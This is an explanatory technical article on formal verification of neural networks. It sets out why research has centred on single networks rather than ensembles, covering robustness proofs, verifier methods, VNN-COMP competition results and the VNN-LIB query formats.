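# Why neural network verification has mostly studied single networks and not ensembles

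## What verification proves and what an ensemble is

Neural network verification applies formal methods, the mathematical study of program correctness, to trained neural networks. A neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers, such as the grey values of an image's pixels, into a list of output numbers. It has many numerical weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. In a classifier, each output is a logit, the raw score for one class, and the network chooses the class with the highest logit. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on examples kept out of training. Verification aims to prove that the network behaves as specified on every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tried.

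Developers often train several classifier networks for the same task, give each the same input and combine their outputs into one decision, because the combination tends to be more accurate than the individual networks. Such a group is called an ensemble, and its networks are called members. Verification research has nevertheless dealt mainly with single networks, and researchers have only partly explained why.

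### Verification queries

A verifier is a program that answers questions of one fixed form, which Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, define as follows. Take a network $N$, a condition $P$ on its input (the precondition) and a condition $Q$ on its output (the postcondition). The verification query is whether some input satisfies both:

$$\exists x:\; P(x)\wedge Q(N(x)).$$

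The answer SAT (satisfiable) means that the verifier has found such an input, and UNSAT means that it has proved none exists. Users normally write the query so that $Q$ describes the output they do not want. UNSAT then proves that this output cannot occur, and any input found is a counterexample. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that to prove a property holds for all inputs in a region, verifiers search for one input that violates it.

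ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network takes five measurements of an encounter with another aircraft (distance, angles, speeds) and chooses one of five pieces of advice. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), one of the benchmark's properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In this example, $P$ restricts the five measurements to such encounters, and $Q$ is the condition that the network advises "clear of conflict". A SAT result would include a specific encounter in which the network gives this wrong advice.

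A verifier can also fail to return a result, usually because it runs out of time. Researchers call a verifier sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it decides every query given enough time.

### Local robustness

Most verification work on classifiers concerns local robustness, the property that small changes to a given input leave the decision alone. Let $x_0$ be an input of correct class $y$, let $f_i(x)$ be the logit for class $i$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change allowed. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ if

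$$\forall x:\;\; \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \min_{i\neq y}\bigl(f_y(x)-f_i(x)\bigr)>0.$$

The expression on the left defines the perturbation ball. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ measures the largest change in any one coordinate, so the ball contains every image in which no pixel has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. The expression on the right is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. The verifier receives the negated property as a query and checks whether the ball contains an input for which some wrong class scores at least as high as $y$. With ten classes, UNSAT means that none of the nine wrong classes does so anywhere in the ball.

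Definitions vary a little. Amir and colleagues require only that every input in the ball get the same label as $x_0$, which is equivalent when the network classifies $x_0$ correctly. Cordeiro and colleagues bound how far the output vector may move, which constrains the scores but not directly the label. Under any of these definitions, a proof covers only one ball, so researchers estimate a classifier's general robustness by repeating the query around many test inputs and reporting the fraction for which they can prove it.

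### Why a test is not a proof

A test evaluates the network on particular inputs, but a perturbation ball contains far too many inputs to test them all. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. If each pixel could take only its two extreme values, the ball would already contain $2^{784}$ images, a number with 237 digits. Testers therefore use attacks, which are algorithms that follow the network's gradients towards a misclassification. A successful attack settles the query as SAT, but an unsuccessful one leaves it undecided.

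Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *SoundnessBench* by building cases where attacks fail although a counterexample exists. They trained networks to be wrong at chosen points but resist attack everywhere else, then discarded every chosen point that a stronger attack could still find. That left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Anyone who relied on those attacks would have passed every perturbation ball containing one of these counterexamples as safe.

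The same problem has arisen unintentionally in defences that combine several predictions. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence against adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to cause an error), scored well against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes an attack adapted to that defence and shows that the defence is not highly robust against it.

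Proofs can be wrong too, because a verifier is software. Zhou and colleagues used their benchmark to find bugs in three well-known verifiers, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Many verifiers also treat networks as functions on the real numbers, but deployed networks compute with rounded numbers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that such proofs may not hold for the network as executed. So an UNSAT answer proves something about a mathematical model of the network, assuming the verifier is correct. The proof still covers every input in the ball, which no amount of sampling can do.

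### Members and combination rules

A network's initial weights are random, and the order of its training examples usually is too, so two runs of the same training procedure produce networks that err on somewhat different inputs. An ensemble exploits these differences. Amir and colleagues define a deep ensemble as a set $\{N_1,\dots,N_k\}$ of independently trained networks whose individual outputs yield a joint classification.

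What "joint" means depends on the combination rule. Under majority voting, or hard voting, each member names one class, and a class wins if more than half of the members name it. Under averaging, or soft voting, the members' scores for each class are averaged and the class with the highest average wins:

$$Z(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i(x),\qquad \text{decision}=\arg\max_j Z(x)_j ,$$

where $Z_i(x)$ is the score vector of member $i$. The scores may be logits, or they may be the probabilities that the softmax function makes from them by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum.

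Take three members and three classes, with logits as shown and the resulting probabilities in brackets.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 3 (0.84) | 1 (0.11) | 0 (0.04) | Cat |
| Member B | 2 (0.67) | 1 (0.24) | 0 (0.09) | Cat |
| Member C | 0 (0.00) | 6 (0.99) | 1 (0.01) | Dog |
| Average | 1.67 (0.50) | 2.67 (0.45) | 0.33 (0.05) | |

Majority voting gives cat, by two votes to one. Averaging the logits gives dog, because member C's score of 6 outweighs the smaller leads that the other two give cat. Averaging the probabilities gives cat again, since no member can contribute more than 1 to any class. A proof about one of these rules therefore does not by itself establish anything about the others. This matters in practice. Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025), in *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, tested their ensembles on images by averaging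 probabilities but verified them by summing logits, because their solver could not handle softmax.

Majority voting also needs a rule for inputs on which no class wins more than half the votes. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) has the ensemble reject such inputs, and it defines a majority ensemble as robust if no input in the ball gives a *wrong* class a majority. An attack that only splits the vote does not succeed under this definition. A stricter definition would require the correct class to keep its majority throughout the ball.

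### Why the members' errors must differ

The usual argument for voting is a piece of probability. Suppose that each member is right with probability $r$, independently of the others. The number of correct votes then follows a binomial distribution, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out for committees of models. For three members with $r=0.9$, the chance of a correct majority is

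$$0.9^3+3\cdot 0.9^2\cdot 0.1=0.972,$$

and for five members it is about 0.991.

An ensemble's advantage depends on its members erring independently. Amir and colleagues give the extreme case of ten members that behave identically on part of the input space, where the ensemble is no more robust than any one of them. Shared errors can even make an ensemble worse than each of its members. If three members each err on 10 per cent of inputs, and every error is shared by exactly two of them, the correct class loses its majority on 15 per cent of inputs.

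Real networks are not independent, especially under attack. Jonas and Evans note that an adversarial input made for one network often fools another trained for the same task. A single bad input inside a perturbation ball is enough to refute robustness, so average behaviour there is irrelevant. An ensemble's robustness depends on whether the ball contains an input on which enough members fail at once.

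Verifying the members separately only partly settles whether an ensemble is robust. If more than half of them provably give the correct class throughout the ball, so does the majority vote. But the ensemble can be robust even when no member is. For example, three members may each misclassify a different input in the ball, while at least two of them are right on every input in it. A verifier can prove that such an ensemble is robust only by considering the members together.

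### The gap and its possible explanations

Kovács and colleagues state in the background section of their October 2025 paper that "most verification research to date has focused on single networks". They support this with only three citations, to papers from 2017 and 2018, and give no count of the literature. Gross, Jansen and colleagues made a similar point in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020), which described approaches to robustness checking as focused on single classifiers, apart from some work on ensembles of decision trees. Jonas and Evans wrote in the same year that the certification methods they built on covered individual models. All three groups were presenting methods for ensembles and had reason to stress the gap, but their accounts agree across five years. Their papers also show that verification research has covered ensembles, though less than single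 networks.

Six explanations are worth testing.

- Solver cost: an ensemble confronts the verifier with several networks at once, and the work can grow exponentially with their number.
- Voting rules that are hard to encode: majority voting is a discrete rule, and the possible distributions of votes multiply the cases a verifier must consider.
- Formats and benchmarks built for one network: the standard languages for queries and the shared test problems left no natural place for a second network.
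- The belief that an ensemble is just a larger network: if so, methods for single networks already cover it and there is nothing separate to study.
- Weak demand: few users may want proofs about ensembles, which cost several times as much to run as one network.
- The availability of other guarantees: researchers can give ensembles guarantees by means that require no solver.

Kovács and colleagues state the first two themselves, writing that ensembles bring additional complexity, particularly under majority voting, whose many vote distributions are hard to encode. Amir and colleagues note that merging $k$ members for the verifier produces a network roughly $k$ times the size of one member, and that verification becomes exponentially harder as networks grow. They describe this as an obstacle to their own task, not as an explanation of the field's history.

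Standard formats may partly explain why verification has mostly studied single networks. Cordeiro and colleagues state that VNN-LIB, the standard query language, and ONNX, the standard file format for networks, can refer to only one network at a time. Roy and colleagues confirm this for version 1.0 of VNN-LIB and add that users got round it by merging networks beforehand. Their examples of tasks with several networks are teacher–student pairs and encoder–decoder systems, so the link to ensembles is an inference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still defines a competition problem as one property, one network and one time limit, but it reports that the new VNN-LIB 2.0 allows several networks in a query.

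Two papers support the premise of the "larger network" view, that an ensemble can be treated as a single network. Jonas and Evans write that averaging "essentially obtains a single model", and Kovács and colleagues treat averaging as one more layer on a fused network. Neither paper says that this made ensembles seem uninteresting to verify.

Two possible explanations, weak demand for ensemble verification and the availability of other guarantees, are entirely inferred. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, acknowledge that an ensemble increases running time and memory, but argue that safety-critical users will often accept the overhead. Those users are also the most likely to want proofs. Their guarantee comes from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a radius within which the decision holds with high statistical confidence. *Exact Certification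 of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) concerns a different threat, false labels in the training data. These papers show that alternatives to solver-based proofs exist, but not whether the alternatives drew effort away from such proofs.

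## What can now be proved about single networks

How much work an ensemble adds for a verifier depends on how hard one network already is to verify. Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Without activation functions, the network would be one linear function, and its smallest margin over a perturbation ball could be found with simple arithmetic. Each ReLU is either inactive, with output 0, or active, with output equal to its input, so a network with $n$ ReLUs can act as up to $2^n$ different linear functions, each on its own part of the input space.

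Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, note that verification is NP-complete for networks with activations of this kind. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Practical verifiers try to rule out most of the $2^n$ cases without examining them one by one.

### Bounding the neurons

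In bound propagation, a verifier starts from the range of each input and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for every neuron, layer by layer, until it has limits on the margin. If the lower limit on the margin is above zero, this proves that the network is locally robust. If not, the network may still be robust, because the limits may be too loose.

A network with two neurons shows where the looseness comes from. Let

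$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1.$$

This function equals $|x|$, so its true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, bounds each neuron's output between 0 and 1, which gives the sum an upper limit of 2. That limit is sound, but no input reaches it, since $x$ would have to be 1 and $-1$ at once. Splitting the input range at 0 lowers the limit to the true maximum of 1. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the second neuron's input is never positive, so the neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. For $x$ between $-1$ and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1.

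Better limits can sometimes make the split unnecessary. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l\ge 0$ or $u\le 0$, the neuron stays in one of its two cases, and researchers call it stable. If $l<0<u$, it is unstable, and a verifier can enclose it between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

This is a linear relaxation. In the example, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ for the first neuron and $(1-x)/2$ for the second. Because both lines are expressed in terms of $x$, the $x$ terms cancel when the lines are added, and the sum is 1.

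Subtraction is harder. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ is never positive on the same range, but interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1. The relaxation uses an upper line for the first neuron and a lower line with slope $\alpha$ for the second. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives a limit of 1, and the best choice, $\alpha=1/4$, gives $1/2$. Splitting the range at 0 gives the true limit, 0. Subtraction comes up all the time in verification because a margin is a difference between two scores.

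The $\alpha$ in $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, the strongest current verifier, refers to that slope. The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with its lines until the bound is in terms of the inputs. It then adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

Even the best slopes give loose limits when the lines bound each neuron separately, so Shmuel and Katz add constraints that cover several neurons together. In the subtraction example, the constraint that $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ is at least $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ when both are active, and that both are 0 otherwise, would give the limit 0 with no split. Computing such constraints for a whole network takes a lot of computing time, so Shmuel and Katz generate them only for a few neurons chosen by a heuristic. Added to the verifier Marabou, the method solved 49 per cent more robustness queries on small digit classifiers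 and cut running time by 17 per cent.

### Splitting into cases

When the bounds do not settle a query, most verifiers use branch and bound. They split the query into two subproblems, compute new bounds for each, discard any subproblem that the bounds prove safe, and split the rest again. The query is UNSAT if every subproblem is discarded, and SAT if any subproblem yields a counterexample. Many verifiers run an attack before branch and bound, since finding a counterexample makes the search unnecessary.

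A verifier can split an input's range, as in the two-neuron example, or split an unstable neuron into its active and inactive cases. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, but images have too many pixels for it, so verifiers split neurons for image networks instead. Thirty unstable neurons can still produce over a billion cases, and the search is feasible only because good bounds eliminate entire branches early.

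This is why the number of unstable neurons matters more than the size of a network. ReLUSplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function it computes. The rewritten network is harder to verify.

### Solvers and reachable sets

Branch and bound over linear relaxations is the leading approach, but verifiers can search the same cases by other means.

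Mixed-integer programming hands the network to a general optimisation solver as a list of linear constraints. Each unstable neuron, with input $z$ and output $a$, gets a variable $\delta$ that may only be 0 or 1:

$$a\ge 0,\quad a\ge z,\quad a\le u\,\delta,\quad a\le z-l(1-\delta).$$

With $\delta=1$ these constraints force $a=z$, and with $\delta=0$ they force $a=0$, so the encoding is exact. If the solver may choose any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear programme, which is fast to solve but gives only a bound. $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN uses the exact encoding on smaller networks.

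SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a separate procedure for arithmetic. For a network, each choice is whether a particular ReLU is active. When the verifier NeuralSAT finds that a combination of choices is impossible, it records the combination and never tries it again.

Reachability methods push a whole set of inputs through the network and check whether the set of possible outputs touches the unwanted region. Many of them use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as sets of the form

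$$\{\,G\epsilon+c \;:\; \epsilon\in[-1,1]^n\,\}.$$

A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre $c$ and moving along each column of a matrix $G$ by an independent amount $\epsilon_i$ between $-1$ and 1. For $x$ between $-1$ and 1, a zonotope can represent $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ as $x/2+1/4+\epsilon_1/4$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ as $-x/2+1/4+\epsilon_2/4$. When these are added, the $x$ terms cancel, which gives the exact range of the sum, 0 to 1. The verifiers CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which add linear constraints on $\epsilon$ and can describe the reachable outputs exactly if the verifier splits the set at every unstable ReLU.

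### From Reluplex to GPUs

Research on proving properties of neural networks is decades old, but the current field largely grew out of Reluplex, an SMT-based verifier that Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017. Reluplex extended the simplex algorithm, a classic method for linear programmes. It let candidate solutions violate ReLU constraints temporarily, repaired the violations one at a time, and split a neuron into cases only when repairs kept failing. Its test case was ACAS Xu, whose 45 networks have 300 neurons each. Ladner and colleagues report that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

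Verification methods using branch and bound, mixed-integer programming, star sets and the first CROWN bounds all appeared in 2018 and 2019. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 survey by Meng, Bai and colleagues, covers 39 works on robustness verification alone. Most dealt with plain multilayer classifiers and three activation functions.

The next large gain came from graphics processors (GPUs). Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so a GPU can bound many subproblems at once, which a conventional linear-programming solver cannot easily do. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query, and $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. Better hardware does not explain all of this progress, because nnenum proved all 139 of the properties that hold without using a GPU, although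 it also gave one wrong answer.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs every verifier on the same problems and equally priced hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, ranked seven tools, with $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN first and NeuralSAT second. The July 2026 edition ranked thirteen. The table gives results on its 3,373-query regular track for the top six and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool.

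| Verifier | Place 2025 | Place 2026 | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

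The winner settled 3,164 queries, or 94 per cent. SuperSimple's results show how much of that depends on branching, because it runs one attack, then optimised bound propagation, and never branches. It found nearly as many counterexamples as the leaders but little more than a quarter as many proofs. Part of that gap exists because the designers of some benchmarks removed queries that simple bounds could settle. On ACAS Xu, which is a fairer comparison, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties.

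Splitting also finds counterexamples that attacks miss. On a set of 60 queries built around hidden counterexamples, SuperSimple found none, while $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN found 45. The winner's only wrong answer was also on this set.

The last column of the table includes false proofs as well as SAT answers without a valid counterexample. Agate, which came last, had 955 such answers, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. A false UNSAT is much harder to catch, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and can refute a claimed proof only if another tool produces a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, searches for extreme outputs without computing guaranteed limits, and its developer calls its UNSAT answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited it with 204 proved properties.

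This affects the most surprising result of 2026. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 queries about vision transformers, while $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN reported 123 and no other tool reported more than 111. No tool contradicted ACT's results. However, the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all queries with findable counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have a much better method for transformers or it may have a bug, and we can't tell which from the scores.

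### Where proofs run out

$\alpha,\beta$-CROWN either failed to settle or wrongly answered 209 regular queries. Five of the 24 benchmarks account for 190 of them: vision transformers (77), CIFAR-100 image classifiers (40), smaller image classifiers with a 30-second limit (28), TinyImageNet classifiers (23), and networks trained to make robustness proofs easier (22). None of these five benchmarks contains the largest networks.

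| Networks | Parameters | Input dimensions | Settled by $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators with a checking network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Residual networks, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
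| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, yet the winner proved all 18 of the VGG-16 properties. Some of those properties let only a single pixel change, which leaves most neurons stable. The image generators have millions of parameters but only five inputs. The headline figure of 138 million parameters is therefore accurate but rather misleading. A verifier can prove some properties of a network that size, but verifiers still often fail on small transformers when every pixel may change by one grey level in 255.

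The competition's networks now go well beyond the plain classifiers of the 2022 survey. They include convolutional and residual networks, small transformers, a cut-down object detector, and models of power grids that contain sines and cosines. Success is uneven. For traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are nearly all $+1$ or $-1$, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

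Kaulen's benchmark of networks trained for provable robustness shows the effect of the remaining failures most clearly. He ran $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. Run one after another, those 2,994 queries would take nearly five weeks and give no answer. Timeouts also make networks harder to compare. One CIFAR-10 classifier was provably robust on 66.0 per cent of test images, with a further 6.6 per cent undecided. A wider version was provably robust on 60.3 per cent, with 14.3 per cent undecided. The wider network's true robustness could be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 per cent, so we can't tell from these proofs which network is more robust.

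### The distance to deployed systems

Language models are far beyond this range. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. It is also a transformer, the architecture on which verifiers do worst. Ladner and Althoff (2026) say in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model.

Researchers can now verify, one layer at a time, the small stand-in networks that are trained to make a language model's internal computations readable. They take a sentence, build a set that covers the effects of replacing its words with synonyms, and prove a limit on how far the stand-in can differ from the original computation anywhere in that set. They have done this for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and for open models with roughly one to two billion. But they build the set at each layer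 from sampled activations instead of carrying it through all the earlier layers, so each proof covers a single layer and no proof connects the layers from input to output.

Attempts to prove properties of a network from input to output have so far required compromises. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2's choice of next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. At a radius of 0.002, the check succeeded for 40 per cent of 50 samples. The method multiplies its computed error bounds by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the success rate was 54 per cent, but sampled inputs violated some of the bounds. With a factor of 2, none did. Because the factor was chosen by testing sampled inputs, there is good evidence that the bounds hold, but not a proof.

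*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that to guarantee something about all possible texts, a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every one, and that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $4\times10^{37}$ possible texts of just eight tokens. A proof needs a set of texts structured enough for the verifier to treat many of them together.

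Better verifiers would not always lead to proofs, either. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21 per cent of cases. For those sentences, the correct answer to a robustness query is SAT, meaning that a counterexample exists.

### Does unfinished work explain the neglect of ensembles?

It would be natural for researchers to put off verifying ensembles until they could verify single networks reliably. This explanation is an inference, since none of the competition reports or surveys discussed here gives it.

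Some indirect support comes from the future directions that Meng and colleagues listed in 2022, which were more complete methods, more complex types of model, better use of optimisation algorithms and a general verification framework. The list does not mention ensembles by name, and single networks presented enough problems to fill it. A competition benchmark on database indexes is a more concrete example. The original index used a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction selects the next network to run. The benchmark's designers call this structure "inconvenient/unsupported to verify", and they trained one larger network to replace it. The tree is not an ensemble, because its networks do not vote on a common input, but it shows that the limits of verifiers have led researchers to replace several networks with one.

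The argument is much weaker for small networks. $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN settled every query in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. An ensemble of five networks the size of ACAS Xu's would have 1,500 ReLUs. Some image classifiers have 1,750, and the winner settled 152 of 180 queries about them at 30 seconds each. Neuron counts are a crude guide to difficulty, as VGG-16 shows, but size alone would not rule out verifying such an ensemble.

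Researchers also took on new kinds of problems before they had solved the old ones. Vision transformers and object detectors entered the competition in 2023, when verifiers were still failing on many CIFAR-100 queries, and verifiers still fail on a fifth of those queries today. As verifiers have become faster, researchers have repeatedly used the extra speed on new architectures and harder single networks. Limited capacity can explain why little is proved about ensembles of large image classifiers, but the neglect of small ensembles seems to be more a matter of priorities.

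Building specialised verifiers is also becoming less laborious. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, over two months. It came within 56 queries of the winner and gave no wrong answers. If the labour of building verifiers once discouraged work on ensembles, it should do so less now, although the computing time for hard queries is still an obstacle.

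## How competitions, file formats and demand favoured single networks

If small ensembles have been neglected largely because of researchers' priorities, the annual competition, VNN-COMP, may be a cause. It gives developers a shared set of problems on which to improve their verifiers, and its rules and file formats limit what those problems can contain.

### The rules of the competition

Kaulen and colleagues set out the 2025 rules, which, like the 2026 rules, define an instance as one property, one network and one timeout. A benchmark is a set of related instances and may contain many networks, but each query concerns only one.

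ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks, but each verification query concerns only one of them. Verifiers check four of its ten properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network.

The rules allow ensembles, since a benchmark designer could merge the members and a combining layer into one file and submit it as a single network. They also allow slow queries, since the time limits within a benchmark can total up to six hours, enough for six one-hour queries. Every benchmark has the same weight in the final score, however many queries it contains.

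Other rules do favour familiar problems. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the rest go into an extended track that some teams skip. NeuralSAT's developers, for example, entered only regular benchmarks in 2025 and 2026. Teams earn 10 points for a right answer and lose 150 for a wrong one, so a team whose verifier barely supports a new kind of query may score higher by skipping those queries.

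### What the 25 benchmarks contain

Kaulen and colleagues describe 22 of the 25 benchmarks used in 2025, and none of the 22 is an ensemble. Seventeen consist of single networks, and the other five join several networks, or a network and other components, in one file. The three benchmarks they do not describe are an aerospace benchmark, an object detector and a set of malware classifiers.

| Benchmark | What the file joins | What the verifier has to prove |
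|---|---|---|
| cGAN | An image generator and a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the image | The estimate is close to the distance requested from the generator |
| LinearizeNN | An image generator and a controller for a taxiing aircraft | The controller's output stays close to a given linear model |
| Dist Shift | A generator that distorts a handwritten digit and a digit classifier | The classifier is right about every distorted version |
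| LSNC-ReLU | A drone controller and a network that imitates the drone's motion | The controlled drone is stable within a given region |
| cersyve | A network that certifies states as safe, a controller and a model of the system's motion | Certified states obey the safety constraints and lead only to other certified states |

In all five, one component's output becomes another's input. No benchmark has the structure of an ensemble, whose members process the same input in parallel. Designers evidently knew how to merge networks and did so when their application required it.

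Two of the seventeen are borderline cases. The power-grid benchmark attaches physical formulas to a trained network, but these are not a second trained network. NN4Sys, the collection that includes the database index, also contains monotonicity properties, which require the larger of two inputs to produce the larger output. Such a property compares two runs of one network, so the file presumably has to contain two copies of that network.

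Benchmark designers already had networks they could have combined. The CORA benchmark uses one architecture, trained by three different methods on each of three image datasets. Each dataset therefore has three classifiers with the same inputs and classes, and a combining layer would turn them into a three-member ensemble. Instead, each query concerns a single classifier. The vision transformer benchmark likewise has two transformers for the same ten classes, with 100 queries about each.

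### Why VNN-LIB 1.0 could name only one network

VNN-COMP adopted VNN-LIB in 2021, at its second edition. A query in version 1.0 is a list of constraints on variables whose names have fixed meanings. As Roy and colleagues explain, names beginning with X stand for the network's inputs and names beginning with Y for its outputs. The constraint

```
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

means that output 0 is no greater than output 1. The query does not mention the network at all, because the user supplies it in a separate ONNX file. This works as long as there is only one network. With two, nothing in the language could indicate which network's output `Y0` is.

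A user who wanted to check a property involving two ensemble members, each with three classes, therefore had to join their files into one network with a shared input and six outputs. `Y0` to `Y2` would be one member's outputs, and `Y3` to `Y5` the other's.

Roy and colleagues object that merging prevents solvers from sharing bounds between copies of the same network. When a query runs one network on two inputs, a solver can sometimes reuse a neuron's bounds from one copy when analysing the other, but a merged file does not record that its two halves are identical. This objection is much weaker for ensembles because their members have different weights, so a bound proved for a neuron in one member does not generally hold for the corresponding neuron in another.

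Their other objection, that the merged file is not what the developer deploys, applies fully to ensembles. A deployed ensemble may consist of five network files and some ordinary code that counts votes, and a proof about the merged file covers that system only if the merging script reproduced all of it correctly. Even a correct merge may round numbers differently than the deployed system does. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found cases where the same counterexample gave different outputs on different hardware, and the difference was enough to change whether it violated the property.

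The format was inconvenient, but benchmark designers repeatedly worked around its limits. The LinearizeNN benchmark needed a property that related outputs to inputs, which VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express, so its designers added connections that copied the inputs to the output layer. The power-grid designers put their formulas inside the network because the format had no sines or cosines. Experts could also avoid merging networks by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues describe CAISAR, a platform that lets users write specifications referring to several networks and passes the resulting queries to existing verifiers.

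A determined researcher could therefore have verified an ensemble in any year of the competition. The limit probably discouraged mainly casual attempts. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a single robustness query for a small image classifier takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB 1.0, and anyone curious about ensembles would also have had to write a script to merge the networks.

### Two members in one query

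In July 2025, Daggitt circulated a draft that allowed several networks in a query (*Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*, 2025). Two of his master's students, Roy and Antony, were developing it with the Italian team behind the original standard. Daggitt announced the finished version that December (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, 2025), and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026. The single-network limit had lasted through five competitions, yet a small group removed it without any new verification algorithm, which suggests that few people had pressed for the change earlier.

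In version 2.0, each network gets a declaration that names it and its inputs and outputs. The query below specifies a mutual error of two members, A and B, each with two inputs and three classes. The correct class is 0, and the perturbation ball contains every input within 0.1 of the point (0.5, 0.5). A complete query would begin with a line giving the language version.

```
(declare-network A
  (declare-input  XA real [2])
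  (declare-output YA real [3]))

(declare-network B
  (isomorphic-to A)
  (declare-input  XB real [2])
  (declare-output YB real [3]))

; both members receive the same input
(assert (== XA[0] XB[0]))
(assert (== XA[1] XB[1]))

; the input lies in the perturbation ball
(assert (and (>= XA[0] 0.4) (<= XA[0] 0.6)))
(assert (and (>= XA[1] 0.4) (<= XA[1] 0.6)))

; in each member, a wrong class scores at least as high as class 0
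(assert (or (>= YA[1] YA[0]) (>= YA[2] YA[0])))
(assert (or (>= YB[1] YB[0]) (>= YB[2] YB[0])))
```

An UNSAT result would prove that A and B never err on the same input in the ball. A SAT result would include an input on which both err. The type `real` allows the verifier to ignore rounding.

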